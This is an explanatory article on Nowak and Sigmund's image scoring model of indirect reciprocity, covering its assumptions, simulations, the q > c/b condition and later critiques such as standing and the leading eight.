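# Nowak and Sigmund's image scoring model of indirect reciprocity

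## How does the image scoring model work?

In indirect reciprocity, a person who helps someone later receives help from someone else. For example, Ann gives something up to help Ben, and later Cara, who knows what Ann did, helps Ann. In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published a model in *Nature* in which this kind of help can spread by natural selection, even among players who will almost never meet twice. Each player has a public score that rises when they help and falls when they refuse, and players can decide whether to help someone based on that person's score. The model is part of evolutionary game theory, which studies how the shares of different strategies in a population change when strategies with higher payoffs leave more copies of themselves.

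### The puzzle of costly help

Suppose that an act of help lowers the helper's reproductive success by c and raises the recipient's by a larger amount b. Together they gain b − c, but the helper is worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* states that altruism by definition disadvantages the individual that practises it, so it seems that altruism cannot evolve if selection acts only between individuals.

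By the 1990s biologists had several answers to this problem. In kin selection, individuals help relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. In group selection, groups with many helpers outdo groups with few. Robert Trivers's *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971) gave a third answer, direct reciprocity, in which the recipient returns the help. It showed how selection can work against a cheat who takes help and returns none, and applied the idea to cleaning symbioses, warning cries in birds and human beings. With b = 1 and c = 0.1, two players who help each other earn 0.9 each. A player who accepts help and gives none earns 1 and leaves the other with −0.1, so refusing always earns more in a single exchange. Helping can be worthwhile only if the same two players may meet again.

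That prospect is missing when the recipient is a stranger whom the helper will never see again. People still help in such cases, and Trivers had already mentioned the possibility of "generalised altruism", in which someone who has received help responds by helping a third individual. In their review *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (2005) call this upstream reciprocity. The help goes to whoever comes next, whether or not that person has ever helped anyone, so when players meet at random, defectors, who never help, can live off the others and take over.

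The term "indirect reciprocity" comes from the biologist Richard Alexander, who based his account of moral systems on it in two books, published in 1979 and 1987. Alexander expected the return for helping to come from third parties or from society at large, and he tied it to reputation. In his account, members of a group continually assess one another by how they treat others. *The basis of morality* (Sigmund, 2013) picks out two routes that Alexander described. In the first, A helps B, B helps C, and C helps A. In the second, A helps B, C sees this and later helps A, and A then helps C.

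Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed the ring in 1989 and found, according to Mohtashemi and Mui's *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by social information*, that indirect reciprocity is unlikely to matter unless groups are relatively small. The return has to pass through every member of the ring, and a single refusal breaks it. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (1998), which prints their *Nature* article with a companion paper, Nowak and Sigmund attribute this discouraging result to the lack of image scores in Boyd and Richerson's model. Their own model follows Alexander's other route but omits its last step. C helps A after seeing A help B, D helps C after seeing C help A, and nobody needs to meet the same person again.

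### Scores and strategies

The model is based on the donor game. The computer picks two players at random from the population and makes one the donor and the other the recipient. The donor alone decides whether to help. If the donor helps, the donor loses c and the recipient gains b. If the donor refuses, neither gains or loses anything.

Each player has an image score, a whole number that starts at 0. It rises by one each time the player helps as a donor and falls by one each time the player refuses. Being a recipient leaves it unchanged. It doesn't matter who the recipient is, so refusing a defector lowers the score by one, just as refusing a generous player does. The term "image scoring" means judging donors only by whether they helped.

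A strategy is also a whole number, k. A player with strategy k helps if the recipient's score is at least k, and otherwise refuses. In the basic simulation, scores run from −5 to +5 and strategies from −5 to +6. A player with k = −5 is an unconditional helper, because no score is lower than −5. A player with k = +6 is a defector, who never helps because no score is that high. For players with any other k, the decision depends on the recipient's score.

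Nowak and Sigmund call strategies with k ≤ 0 cooperative because players who use them help newcomers, who start with a score of 0. If every player had a k of 1 or more, everyone would start with a score too low to qualify for help, so every donor would refuse and no score could ever rise.

Among the cooperative strategies, k = 0 is the most discriminating. It is the highest threshold at which a player still helps newcomers, and a player who uses it refuses anyone who has refused more often than they have helped. A player with k = −1 tolerates one surplus refusal, and a player with k = −4 tolerates four. Even a player with k = 0 forgives some refusals, because help given offsets them. Someone who has helped twice and refused once has a score of +1 and still gets help. Below, "discriminator" means a player who helps recipients with a good score and refuses those with a bad one, with k = 0 as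 the standard case.

### Four players, four meetings

In a small example, b = 1, c = 0.1, and four players each start with a score of 0. Ben is a defector (k = 6), Cara is an unconditional helper (k = −5), and Ann and Dan are discriminators (k = 0).

| Donor | Recipient and score | Decision | Donor's new score | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben (k = 6) | Cara, 0 | refuses | −1 | none |
| Ann (k = 0) | Ben, −1 | refuses | −1 | none |
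| Dan (k = 0) | Ann, −1 | refuses | −1 | none |
| Cara (k = −5) | Ann, −1 | helps | +1 | Cara −0.1, Ann +1 |

Ben immediately loses out by refusing, because Ann sees his score of −1 and gives him nothing. Ann's score then falls to −1 too, even though she refused only a defector, and Dan, who applies the same rule, turns her away. If she had helped Ben, she would have lost 0.1, but her score would have risen to +1 and she would have received 1 from Dan, so refusing left her 0.9 worse off. Dan then loses a point for refusing Ann. Cara, who ignores scores, has the best reputation of the four but, at this stage, the lowest payoff.

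### From one generation to the next

In the basic simulation, the computer draws 125 pairs from 100 players in each generation. Each player takes part in 2.5 meetings on average, about half of them as donor. About eight players in each generation are never drawn and earn nothing.

At the end of the generation, the players leave offspring in proportion to their total payoff, and the offspring use their parent's strategy. Nobody can leave a negative number of offspring, so a payoff like Cara's −0.1 is a problem. Nowak and Sigmund therefore add 0.1 in each interaction to keep payoffs from falling below zero. Then all the old players disappear, the new ones start with a score of 0, and another round of random meetings begins. No player calculates or plans anything. According to the 2005 review, evolutionary game theory requires only that successful strategies spread, which can happen through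 imitation or learning as well as through birth.

The shares of the strategies change for two reasons, and much of the later argument about the model depends on the difference between them. One is selection, which makes a strategy more common when it has a higher payoff than the others. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, no rare alternative can displace it by natural selection. Universal defection is stable against a single discriminator. The discriminator helps any recipient who still has a score of 0, loses 0.1 in payoff each time, and never gets help in return because everyone else defects.

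The other reason is random drift, a change in the strategies' shares that comes about by chance rather than through differences in payoff. In a population where everyone has k = 0, all scores start at 0, so every donor helps and no score ever drops below 0. An unconditional helper added to this population behaves exactly as the others do and earns the same on average. Selection therefore favors neither strategy, and the share of unconditional helpers rises or falls by chance. According to Nowak and Sigmund's review, simulations in this field typically use 50 to 100 players, a range based on estimates of the size of hunter-gatherer groups, and drift can strongly affect evolution in populations this small.

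A lone defector among discriminators, by contrast, does behave differently from them. The defector saves c at every turn as donor but loses help once the first refusal becomes known. The loss can outweigh the saving only if the chance of knowing a stranger's score exceeds c/b, and the outcome also depends on the number of meetings in a lifetime.

### What the model takes for granted

Nowak and Sigmund were frank about the simplification. They expected real indirect reciprocity to involve planning, deception and manipulation, and they argued that its basic mechanism would come into view only in drastically simplified models. The basic version rests on these assumptions:

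- Everyone sees every act. Each player has a single score, the same in all eyes, and no one can lie about it. Nowak and Sigmund treat this as an idealisation, and they also built a version in which only the recipient and a few onlookers learn what the donor did.
- Scores are not hereditary. A helper's child cannot live on the parent's good name, and a defector's child gets a fresh start, which means that a discriminator will help that child until its first refusal.
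- The same two players practically never meet again. With 99 possible partners and two or three meetings in a lifetime, a player has only about a 3 per cent chance of meeting anyone twice. A chain of help that leads back to the original donor is also very unlikely, so neither direct reciprocity nor Boyd and Richerson's ring can account for any cooperation that appears.
- Donors make no mistakes. A player who means to help always does. Later models let donors fail now and then, through error or because they have nothing to give, and this changes the dynamics considerably.
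- Strategies pass unchanged from parent to offspring, apart from rare mutations in some of the simulations.

The players also form one well-mixed population. There are no rival groups in the model, so group selection cannot be doing the work unnoticed.

The model isolates indirect reciprocity by ruling out second meetings between players, whereas Alexander saw it as growing out of direct reciprocity when other people are watching. In real communities the two occur together. In 2013, Sigmund called models that isolate indirect reciprocity artificial devices, good for thought experiments but far from reality, and he doubted that Alexander would have found the later study of formal assessment rules useful. Still, if cooperation can last without second meetings, then reputation is enough to sustain it, which is hard to establish when old partners keep returning each other's favours.

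### Discriminators and tit for tat

The discriminator resembles tit for tat, the best-known strategy of direct reciprocity, which helps a partner at the first meeting and afterwards does whatever that partner did last time. Tit for tat became famous through the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, and he and the biologist W. D. Hamilton then used it to explain how cooperation could evolve between players who meet repeatedly. The discriminator also starts by helping and withholds help from those who refuse it. But a tit for tat player relies only on past dealings with the partner, while a discriminator also uses what the partner did to other people. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) describes this as a contrast between individual memories and a group's collective memories.

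This difference is decisive in the 1998 model because practically every meeting is a first meeting. A tit for tat player would therefore help everyone, including defectors, just as an unconditional helper would. Ann has never dealt with Ben, so she would have given him a benefit of 1 if she played tit for tat, but as a discriminator she can act on what he did to Cara. Nowak and Sigmund regard this ability as an essential advantage for anyone who deals with many people but only a few times with each.

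Before the image scoring model, Gregory Pollock and Lee Dugatkin studied a strategy that combined direct reciprocity with reputation. Their 1992 "observer tit for tat" plays ordinary tit for tat, except that it refuses a new partner at the first meeting if that partner's last act towards someone else was a refusal. Mohtashemi and Mui report that this variant was evolutionarily stable in conditions where plain tit for tat was not, and they believe Pollock and Dugatkin's study was the first theoretical work on reciprocity to use reputation. But its players met the same partner repeatedly and used reputation only to decide their first move with that partner.

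Public information also widens the consequences of a refusal. When a tit for tat player punishes a cheat by refusing to help, the refusal affects only that relationship, whereas Ann's refusal to help Ben lowers her score with everyone whose help she may later need.

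## When does helping pay in the model?

Whether people gain more from a better score than they lose by helping depends on how often they meet and how many of them know and care about each other's scores. Nowak and Sigmund first varied these factors in computer simulations, then worked out exact conditions for a version with only two scores.

### The basic simulations

In the first simulation, Nowak and Sigmund gave 100 players random strategies and let them meet 125 times per generation, with b = 1, c = 0.1 and no mutation. After 10 generations, the strategies k = −1, 0, +2 and +5 had become more common, a mix of helpers and non-helpers. By generation 20, k = −4, −1 and 0 dominated. In generation 150 almost every player had k = 0, and by generation 166 every other strategy had died out.

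This was a single run. Without mutation, a lost strategy cannot return, so every run ends with one strategy. Sometimes that strategy has a k of 1 or more, and nobody helps. The run therefore shows that cooperation can win, but not how often. Cooperation was more likely to win when players met more often.

The second simulation added mutation. Each offspring had a 0.001 probability of receiving a random strategy instead of its parent's. Each generation had 300 meetings, an average of six per player. Cooperation and defection kept alternating over ten million generations. Populations with k = 0 or −1 lasted for a while, then drifted towards k = −4 or −5. Defectors replaced these indiscriminate helpers, and discriminators later replaced the defectors. In simulations without unconditional helpers, cooperation lasted much longer.

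Cooperation could prevail even when players had only about two meetings in a lifetime. With exactly two meetings, a defector loses by refusing to help only if it is the donor first and the recipient second, which happens with probability 1/4. Among fully informed discriminators, its expected loss is 0.25, while it saves only 0.1 because it is the donor once on average.

Cooperation can also spread when many players start with bad scores. In a separate calculation where everyone used k = 0, it spread to the whole population as long as no more than about 73.8 per cent of the players began with a score below 0.

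### When only a few people see each act

In these simulations everyone knew every score. Nowak and Sigmund then let only the recipient and about ten randomly chosen observers learn what a donor had done. Each player kept a private score for every other player, and used 0 for anyone they knew nothing about. The number of meetings rose in proportion to group size, so players averaged 20 meetings each.

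Cooperative strategies made up an average of 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100. The ten observers of a meeting are half of a group of 20 but only a tenth of a group of 100, so a defector in the larger group can keep meeting donors who have not seen it defect. Larger groups therefore need more meetings per player before discriminators can tell defectors from cooperators. Among 100 players, even 20 meetings per player were too few for cooperation to predominate, though this was more than three times as many as in the simulation with full information.

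### Donors who also look at their own score

A donor might also consider how much it would gain from raising its own score. Nowak and Sigmund tried two rules that add a second threshold, h, for the donor's score. Under the "and" rule, a donor helps if the recipient's score is at least k and the donor's own score is below h, since a donor with a high score has little reason to raise it further. Under the "or" rule, either condition is enough, so a donor with a low score can rebuild it by helping anyone.

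| Rule | Meetings with help: 100 players, everyone sees every act | Meetings with help: 20 players, about ten observers per act |
|---|---|---|
| "and" | 55% | 57% |
| "or" | 70% | 80% |

With full information, the most common "and" strategy was k = 0 and h = 1, which stops helping once the donor's own score reaches 1. With about ten observers, it was k = 0 and h = 4. Because only some of the others see each good deed, donors benefit from doing more of them than they would otherwise need to. The "or" rule produced more help, but it also made it easier for defectors to succeed, and defection became the most common single strategy.

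When donors looked only at their own score, they helped in less than 0.1 per cent of meetings. Such donors treat recipients with good and bad scores alike, so a good score doesn't make a player more likely to receive help.

### Deriving q > c/b

The simulations involve too many scores and strategies for a simple formula. In the two-score version, a player is good if they helped the last time they were the donor and bad if they refused. Newcomers start as good. In every round all players form pairs, and each player is equally likely to be the donor or the recipient. A discriminator knows the recipient's score with probability q and otherwise assumes it is good. After each round, another follows with probability w.

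The theory justifies the presumption in favour of strangers. In their companion paper, Nowak and Sigmund let discriminators differ in how readily they trusted an unknown recipient. Once discriminators made up more than c/b of the population, the more trusting ones did better, because the good score they earned by helping was worth more than what they gave up by helping.

If everyone is a discriminator except one defector, the discriminators almost always meet each other, so they help and keep their good scores. In any round, a discriminator has an even chance of losing c and an even chance of gaining b, so it earns ½(b − c) on average.

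The defector never pays c. In round n the defector still has a good score only after being the recipient in all n − 1 earlier rounds, which has a probability of 2^−(n−1). A donor therefore knows of a bad score, and refuses, with probability q(1 − 2^−(n−1)). The discriminator's advantage over the defector in round n is

½[bq(1 − 2^−(n−1)) − c].

The discriminator's advantage over the defector is −c/2 in the first round, because nobody has a bad score yet and the defector saves the cost of helping. The advantage then grows each round towards ½(bq − c). If bq is less than c, it stays negative, and the discriminator falls further behind in every round, however long the generation lasts. This is why cooperation requires q > c/b.

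The early losses also have to be made up. Round n takes place with probability w^(n−1), so the total advantage is the sum of the advantages in each round, weighted by these probabilities:

½[(bq − c)/(1 − w) − 2bq/(2 − w)].

This is positive if q > c/b and the average number of rounds, 1/(1 − w), exceeds (bq + c)/(bq − c).

A single act of help gives a player a good score until their next turn as donor. Before that turn, the player can expect w/(2 − w) turns as recipient, and in each of them a bad score would have lost them the benefit b with probability q. Helping is therefore worthwhile if bqw/(2 − w) exceeds c, which is the previous condition in another form. As w approaches 1, so does the expected number of turns as recipient, and the condition becomes bq > c.

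The table below lists the requirements for b = 1 and c = 0.1. The last column gives the share of discriminators needed at the start when w = 0.9, which means an average of ten rounds.

| q | Average number of rounds must exceed | Share of discriminators needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 24% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 61% |
| 0.11 | 21 | impossible with ten rounds |
| 0.05 | no number suffices | impossible |

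The requirement is modest until q is close to c/b, then rises steeply. At q = 0.11, the discriminator earns less than the defector in each of the first four rounds and gains at most 0.005 per round afterwards, so it needs a long life to recover its early losses.

### Getting started

So far the defector has been alone among discriminators. If discriminators make up only a share x of the population, a bad score does harm only when the donor is a discriminator and also knows the score. The probability of that is qx, which takes the place of q in the condition for helping to pay. The share of discriminators must then exceed

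c(2 − w)/(bwq).

With q = 0.5 and w = 0.9, this is about 24 per cent. Defectors take over below the threshold and disappear above it. A few discriminators among defectors therefore cannot spread by selection, even if q is well above c/b. Their share must first rise above the threshold by chance, as it can in a small population.

Nowak and Sigmund found a similar threshold when they fixed the number of rounds and gave every player one turn in each role per round. With two rounds and full information, discriminators needed a share of more than c/(b − c) to establish themselves, or about 11 per cent for b = 1 and c = 0.1. With more rounds, the threshold fell towards c/b, which is 10 per cent.

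### The likeness to Hamilton's rule

The condition q > c/b closely resembles Hamilton's rule, the central result of kin selection theory. Under this rule, helping a relative can evolve if r > c/b, where r is the relatedness of donor and recipient (1/2 for brothers, 1/8 for first cousins). In their 2005 review, Nowak and Sigmund describe social acquaintance as taking the place of genetic relatedness. If c/b = 0.1, helping a first cousin satisfies Hamilton's rule, and helping a stranger can be stable if donors know the scores of more than one in ten recipients.

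In both cases the cost is certain, but the benefit has to be multiplied by a probability. This is r for kin, which measures how likely the recipient is to carry the same gene for helping, and q for strangers, the chance that a donor will know about a refusal and withhold b in return.

The similarity to kin selection has limits, however. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* (2018) gives simple payoff tables for both mechanisms, leaving out the early rounds in which nobody has a reputation. With the payoffs of the donor game, a discriminator among discriminators earns b − c and a defector among them earns (1 − q)b, so discriminators resist defectors if q > c/b. In the table for kin selection, helpers likewise resist defectors if r > c/b.

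Kin selection and indirect reciprocity differ when helpers are rare. According to the same tables, a lone helper of relatives among defectors earns (rb − c)/(1 + r), which is positive whenever r > c/b, while the defectors earn nothing. A lone discriminator among defectors earns −(1 − q)c, which is a loss unless q = 1. Hamilton's rule therefore tells us both when helping can spread from rarity and when it can survive once common, whereas q > c/b tells us only when it can survive.

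Even to survive, helping requires enough rounds as well as q > c/b. The condition on q also covers only direct invasion by defectors. Whatever the value of q, unconditional helpers can still spread by random drift, which then allows defectors to invade.

The simulation with 100 players and ten observers suggests that cooperation can be uncommon even when the chance of knowing a player's score is well above c/b. Halfway through life, a player has been the donor about five times, and any given member of the group has roughly a 40 per cent chance of having seen at least one of those acts. That is four times c/b, yet cooperative strategies averaged only 18 per cent. The comparison is loose, because seeing one act is not the same as knowing a score and the simulation contained many more strategies than the two-score model.

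### Incomplete information in recent work

Missing information protects defectors, but Nowak and Sigmund noted in 2005 that it can also end a chain of refusals among discriminators, because an uninformed donor may help someone whom an informed donor would have refused. Later researchers have therefore looked more closely at which kinds of ignorance make cooperation harder.

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced natural selection with reinforcement learning, in which each agent adjusts its behaviour in response to its rewards. They kept image scoring and had agents treat unknown partners as good. Discriminating was stable if and only if γq > c/b, where γ is the weight an agent gives to a reward one step in the future. γ plays the same part as w/(2 − w) in the 1998 model, reducing the value of a good score because its reward comes later.

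In simulations by Geng and colleagues, 100 agents started as defectors and learned to discriminate, with b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.9 and γ = 0.999. But the agents were made to refuse bad recipients automatically, so they learned only how to treat good ones. The result supports the condition for helping good players, but it does not show whether agents would learn to refuse bad players when refusing harms them.

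A more general calculation by Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, helps to explain why c/b keeps appearing. They assumed that everyone agrees on each player's reputation and that players meet indefinitely. If donors help good recipients and refuse bad ones, and a donor's earlier reputation does not affect the new judgement, then a good reputation is worth exactly b more than a bad one in the long run. The two-score model gives the same value as w approaches 1, because an act of help then covers a single turn as recipient.

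It matters whether people miss the act or do not know the reputation. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, compared the two cases. In the first, observers see an act only some of the time, and a donor whose act goes unseen keeps the old reputation. This leaves the conditions for stable cooperation unchanged. For example, if observers see only half of all acts, a given refusal is half as likely to damage the donor's reputation, but the damage lasts twice as long on average, so the two effects cancel exactly.

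In the second case, there is some probability that neither the donor nor the observers know the recipient's reputation. Kim and Murase took this set-up from *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2011), which had pointed out that earlier studies allowed for uninformed donors but not uninformed observers. Cooperation again requires qb > c, where q is the probability that the reputation is known. Full cooperation also requires donors to help unknown recipients and to earn a good name by doing so, much as the 1998 discriminators presume that strangers are good.

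Kim and Murase also let donors punish bad recipients instead of merely refusing to help them. A donor who punishes gives up α to reduce the recipient's payoff by β. Having a bad name then makes a recipient worse off by b + β, and cooperation can be stable if q(b + β) exceeds both c and α. For b = 1, c = 0.1, α = 0.05 and β = 0.4, punishment lowers the required q from 0.10 to about 0.07. Image scoring is not among the stable rules they found. Those rules do not make it worthwhile to help a bad recipient, whereas under image scoring this improves the donor's name as much as helping a good one.

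The cancellation for unseen acts depends on two further assumptions. Players must live long enough for a lasting reputation to matter, since someone with a bad name and little time left may never get the chance to repair it in public. They must also share their opinions, because private opinions diverge when observers see fewer acts. According to Kim and Murase, earlier work found that when opinions are fully independent, no rule can keep cooperation evolutionarily stable in a population where everyone follows it.

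## Why would anyone refuse to help a player with a bad score?

A discriminator who refuses to help a defector saves c, but gives up a good score and may lose b later as a result. If discriminators are common and well informed enough to make helping a good player worthwhile, helping a bad one is also worthwhile, because image scoring gives the same credit for both. But if everyone helps everyone, a bad score has no consequences and defectors prosper. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* calls this image scoring's "Achilles heel".

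In 1998, Nowak and Sigmund noted that a discriminator's own score falls when it refuses to help a low scorer. In their 2005 review, they connected this to the collapses of cooperation in their simulations. Both a selfish player who helps only to keep a high score and an altruist who cares only about others will help a defector.

### How cooperation collapses and returns

Without defectors or mistakes, the shares of discriminators and unconditional helpers change only by random drift. Discriminators need to exceed a threshold share of the population to get started, and once drift takes them below it, defectors can invade. The defectors exploit the unconditional helpers and replace them, and cooperation returns only when chance lifts the discriminators above the threshold again. This cycle recurred throughout the long simulations of 1998.

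Nowak and Sigmund also found that defectors can protect cooperation by trying to invade often. They showed this for a fixed number of rounds in which every player has one turn in each role. With two rounds, full information, b = 1 and c = 0.1, the fate of a few defectors depends on the share of discriminators among the helpers:

- Above 20 per cent, the defectors earn less than the others and disappear at once.
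- Between 11 and 20 per cent, they multiply at first, mainly at the expense of the unconditional helpers. Discriminators lose less because they refuse known defectors in the second round. Their share grows until the defectors die out, and it ends up above 20 per cent.
- Below 11 per cent, the defectors take over.

If defectors appear often, some will probably arrive while the share of discriminators is in the middle range, and their failed invasion raises that share again. If defectors appear rarely, the share can drift through that range before any arrive.

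This protection is fragile. With ten rounds instead of two, the middle range shrinks to between 10 and 11 per cent. If the probability of another round is constant, the range disappears, and defectors either fail immediately or win.

### The recipient's score should not matter

Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein objected in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocation* (2001) that only a donor's own score affects how others will treat the donor later. A donor who wants the highest payoff should therefore ignore the recipient's score and help just often enough to keep their own score acceptable. Discriminators, who refuse to help players with bad scores, do worse than donors who follow this strategy, so selection should remove the discrimination on which cooperation in the model depends.

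Their simulations support the objection. Donors helped less often when there was gene flow between groups than in a single isolated group. Chance strongly affects a small isolated group, whereas migration makes the groups behave more like one large population. The decline therefore suggests that drift, rather than any advantage of discriminating, had produced much of the cooperation.

The 2005 review warns that in models with many partly separate groups, indirect reciprocity can be confused with group selection, which also favours altruism. That warning is fair in general but does little to weaken this result, because group selection would have increased helping in the connected groups, and there was less helping in those groups than in the isolated one.

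Nowak and Sigmund replied more directly that refusal under image scoring is a form of costly punishment, which benefits the community at the punisher's expense. They considered it highly plausible that people would discriminate even at a loss to themselves, since experiments with other games show that people pay to punish cheats. But evidence of how people behave doesn't explain how a tendency to discriminate could survive natural selection in the model, where discriminators bear the loss and everyone shares the benefit.

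### Mistakes make the problem worse

Real donors sometimes fail to help when they mean to. *A tale of two defectors* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2003) showed that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once such errors occur. *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard* (Brandt and Sigmund, 2005) gave a short proof showing why.

Suppose each player is a donor once and a recipient once in every round, and an intended act of help succeeds with probability r. Let z be the share of discriminators and g the share of players with a good score. As before, a discriminator knows a recipient's score with probability q and otherwise assumes it is good.

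An unconditional helper pays cr per round on average. In return, the helper gets something that a defector does not, which is help from informed discriminators. This requires the recipient's last attempt to help to have succeeded, the present donor to be a discriminator who knows about it, and the donor's own attempt to succeed. The extra help is worth br²qz on average, so the unconditional helper's advantage over a defector is

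r(brqz − c).

A discriminator tries to help only when the recipient's score is unknown or known to be good, which happens with probability f = 1 − q + qg. Compared with an unconditional helper, the discriminator pays the cost a fraction f as often and has a good score a fraction f as often. The discriminator's advantage over a defector is therefore

f × r(brqz − c).

If f is 0.9, for example, a discriminator gets 90 per cent of an unconditional helper's advantage. When that advantage is zero, all three strategies earn the same. The same proportion holds in the first round, when nobody has yet earned a bad score.

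With b = 1, c = 0.1, q = 0.5 and r = 0.95, discriminators, unconditional helpers and defectors do equally well when discriminators make up about 21 per cent of the population. Above that level, both kinds of helper do better than defectors, but unconditional helpers do best because mistakes give some players bad scores, and discriminators damage their own scores by refusing to help those players. Selection therefore reduces the share of discriminators to 21 per cent, where any small chance decrease allows defectors to take over. Without errors, discriminators decline only through random drift.

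Michael Fishman found in 2003 that a mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers could repel defectors if everyone lived for the same number of rounds. In his model, all players start together, so the share of good scores, g, changes as they age. Brandt and Sigmund thought it more realistic for players to join an existing population one at a time, which keeps g constant throughout a player's life. Their result then holds for any distribution of the number of rounds, including when everyone plays the same number. It also holds if discriminators distrust strangers, or if they help whenever the recipient's score is good or their own is bad.

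### Learning more scores with age

Brandt and Sigmund also found a way to keep image scoring stable. They took the idea from Mohtashemi and Mui. In Mohtashemi and Mui's model, a player who receives help also gains the donor's acquaintances. Brandt and Sigmund assumed only that players know more people's scores as they grow older.

Players' growing knowledge of scores breaks the tie because a refusal affects a discriminator's payoff and reputation at different times. In each round, discriminators keep the payoff they would have given up by helping players they now know have bad scores. Others judge them by the previous round, when they knew fewer scores and so refused fewer players. In any round, they therefore benefit from more refusals than they are penalized for.

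Let q now be the average chance of knowing a score over a lifetime, and let s, which is smaller, be the average of that chance one round earlier. Discriminators and unconditional helpers earn the same when the share of discriminators is c/(brs). At that share, both do better than defectors if lives are long enough. For example, if q = 0.5, s = 0.4 and the other values are as before, the stable mixture contains about 26 per cent discriminators. Helpers then lose 0.095 relative to defectors in the first round but gain about 0.024 in each later one, so they earn more than defectors overall after more than four further rounds.

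The argument also works in the opposite case, where discriminators distrust strangers and their circle of acquaintances shrinks. Either way, as Brandt and Sigmund remarked, people should become less generous with age. But the result shows image scoring surviving only as part of a mixture of strategies, and defectors still win if there are too few discriminators at the start.

### Excusing justified refusals

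A more obvious solution is to stop blaming people for refusing to help defectors. The economist Robert Sugden had proposed such a rule, called standing, in 1986. Everyone starts with a good reputation, and a player loses it by refusing to help someone who is good. A good player who refuses to help a bad one stays good, so if Ann refuses Ben because he is a known defector, Dan will still help her.

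This gives Ann a reason to refuse, since she saves c and loses nothing. Errors now put unconditional helpers at a disadvantage, since they keep giving up c to help bad players but earn no better reputation than discriminators. Accordingly, Panchanathan and Boyd found that standing can make cooperation evolutionarily stable when mistakes occur.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa then searched systematically for rules that work. In their model, each player is either good or bad, and everyone agrees on which. An assessment rule gives the donor a new reputation based on the donor's act, the donor's old reputation and the recipient's reputation. These three factors combine in eight ways, and each combination can lead to either reputation, so there are 256 possible assessment rules. A donor deciding whether to help can consider both players' reputations, which allows 16 rules of action and 4,096 strategies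 in total.

Only eight rules for judging players, known as the "leading eight", proved evolutionarily stable and maintained cooperation. All eight treat helping a good player as good and refusing one as bad, and all allow a good player to refuse a bad one without blame. They differ in whether they count a donor as good or bad after a good donor helps a bad recipient, or after a bad donor helps or refuses a bad recipient.

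None of the eight uses image scoring. The table compares image scoring with three other rules that Nowak and Sigmund describe in their review, for a donor who starts out good.

| Rule | Helps a good player | Refuses a good player | Helps a bad player | Refuses a bad player | Among the eight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad | no |
| Standing | good | bad | good | good | yes |
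| Judging | good | bad | bad | good | yes |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad | no |

Image scoring's absence from this list does not by itself rule it out. Ohtsuki and Iwasa looked for strategies that are stable when everyone uses them, but Brandt and Sigmund pointed out that a stable mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers could also sustain cooperation. The result on errors is a stronger objection because it applies to this mixture too.

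### The case for a simple rule

In 2005, Nowak and Sigmund accepted that image scoring is not evolutionarily stable, but defended it mainly for its simplicity. To judge Ann by standing, an observer who sees her refuse Ben must know whether Ben was bad, which depends on whom Ben had refused and what that person had done before. With image scoring, the observer only needs to know what Ann did.

They also considered image scoring hard to fool. A selfish donor could justify a refusal by lying about the recipient, but someone using image scoring "judges the action and ignores the stories". They expected image scoring to play the same part in indirect reciprocity as tit for tat does in direct reciprocity. Tit for tat is not evolutionarily stable either, but it can start cooperation where defection is common.

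The comparison with tit for tat is the weakest part of the defence. Discriminators in a well-mixed population still need chance to raise them above a threshold, and even then they can't sustain cooperation on their own. According to the review's analysis of the three basic strategies, cooperation can last in the long run, chance aside, only if other conditional strategies emerge.

The argument from simplicity has held up better, because standing works well only if people agree about one another. Nowak and Sigmund raised this problem in 1998, although they thought standing was a good approximation to how human communities work. Suppose Ann thinks Ben is bad, but Dan thinks he is good. When Ann refuses to help Ben, Dan considers her refusal unjustified and later refuses to help her. Anyone who shares Ann's opinion of Ben then thinks badly of Dan, so the disagreement about Ben has led to disagreements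 about Ann and Dan. Under image scoring, everyone who sees Ann's refusal judges her the same way, whatever they think of Ben.

This difference can change which rule does best. The 2005 review cites a computer tournament by Nobuyuki Takahashi and Rie Mashima in which shunning won when there were errors in perception and only a few rounds. Under that rule, donors who meet a bad player become bad whatever they do, which Nowak and Sigmund called "grossly unfair". Later researchers tried to repair the leading eight by letting observers keep a graded score instead of judging players only as good or bad. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* reports that this can work. The basic simulation of 1998 also used graded scores.

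Image scoring avoids one problem of standing, but it still discourages players from refusing to help someone with a bad score. Even when everyone agrees about reputations, refusing lowers the refuser's own score, which makes others less likely to help them later.

### Can past actions be enough?

Economists have studied whether cooperation can last when people see only what a partner did, not to whom. Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin, in *Observations on Cooperation* (2018), considered a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each player sees a few of the partner's past actions, and a small minority of players behave in a fixed way. Heller and Mohlin found that cooperation can be stable if defecting gains a player more against a defector than against a cooperator and the temptation to defect is not too large, but that it cannot be stable if defecting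 gains more against a cooperator.

In the first case, a player who sees signs of past defection expects the partner to defect again, and so has a selfish reason to defect too. The donor game lies on the boundary between the two cases. Refusing saves c whether the other player is generous or selfish, so a donor has no additional reason to refuse a defector. This is Leimar and Hammerstein's objection in another form, and the difficulty seems to depend partly on the game's very simple payoffs.

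In *On the stability of cooperation under indirect reciprocity with first-order information* (2016), Ulrich Berger and Ansgar Grüne showed that, for the donor game itself, the result that errors undermine cooperation depends on having only two scores. With a more general image score, errors can stabilise cooperation.

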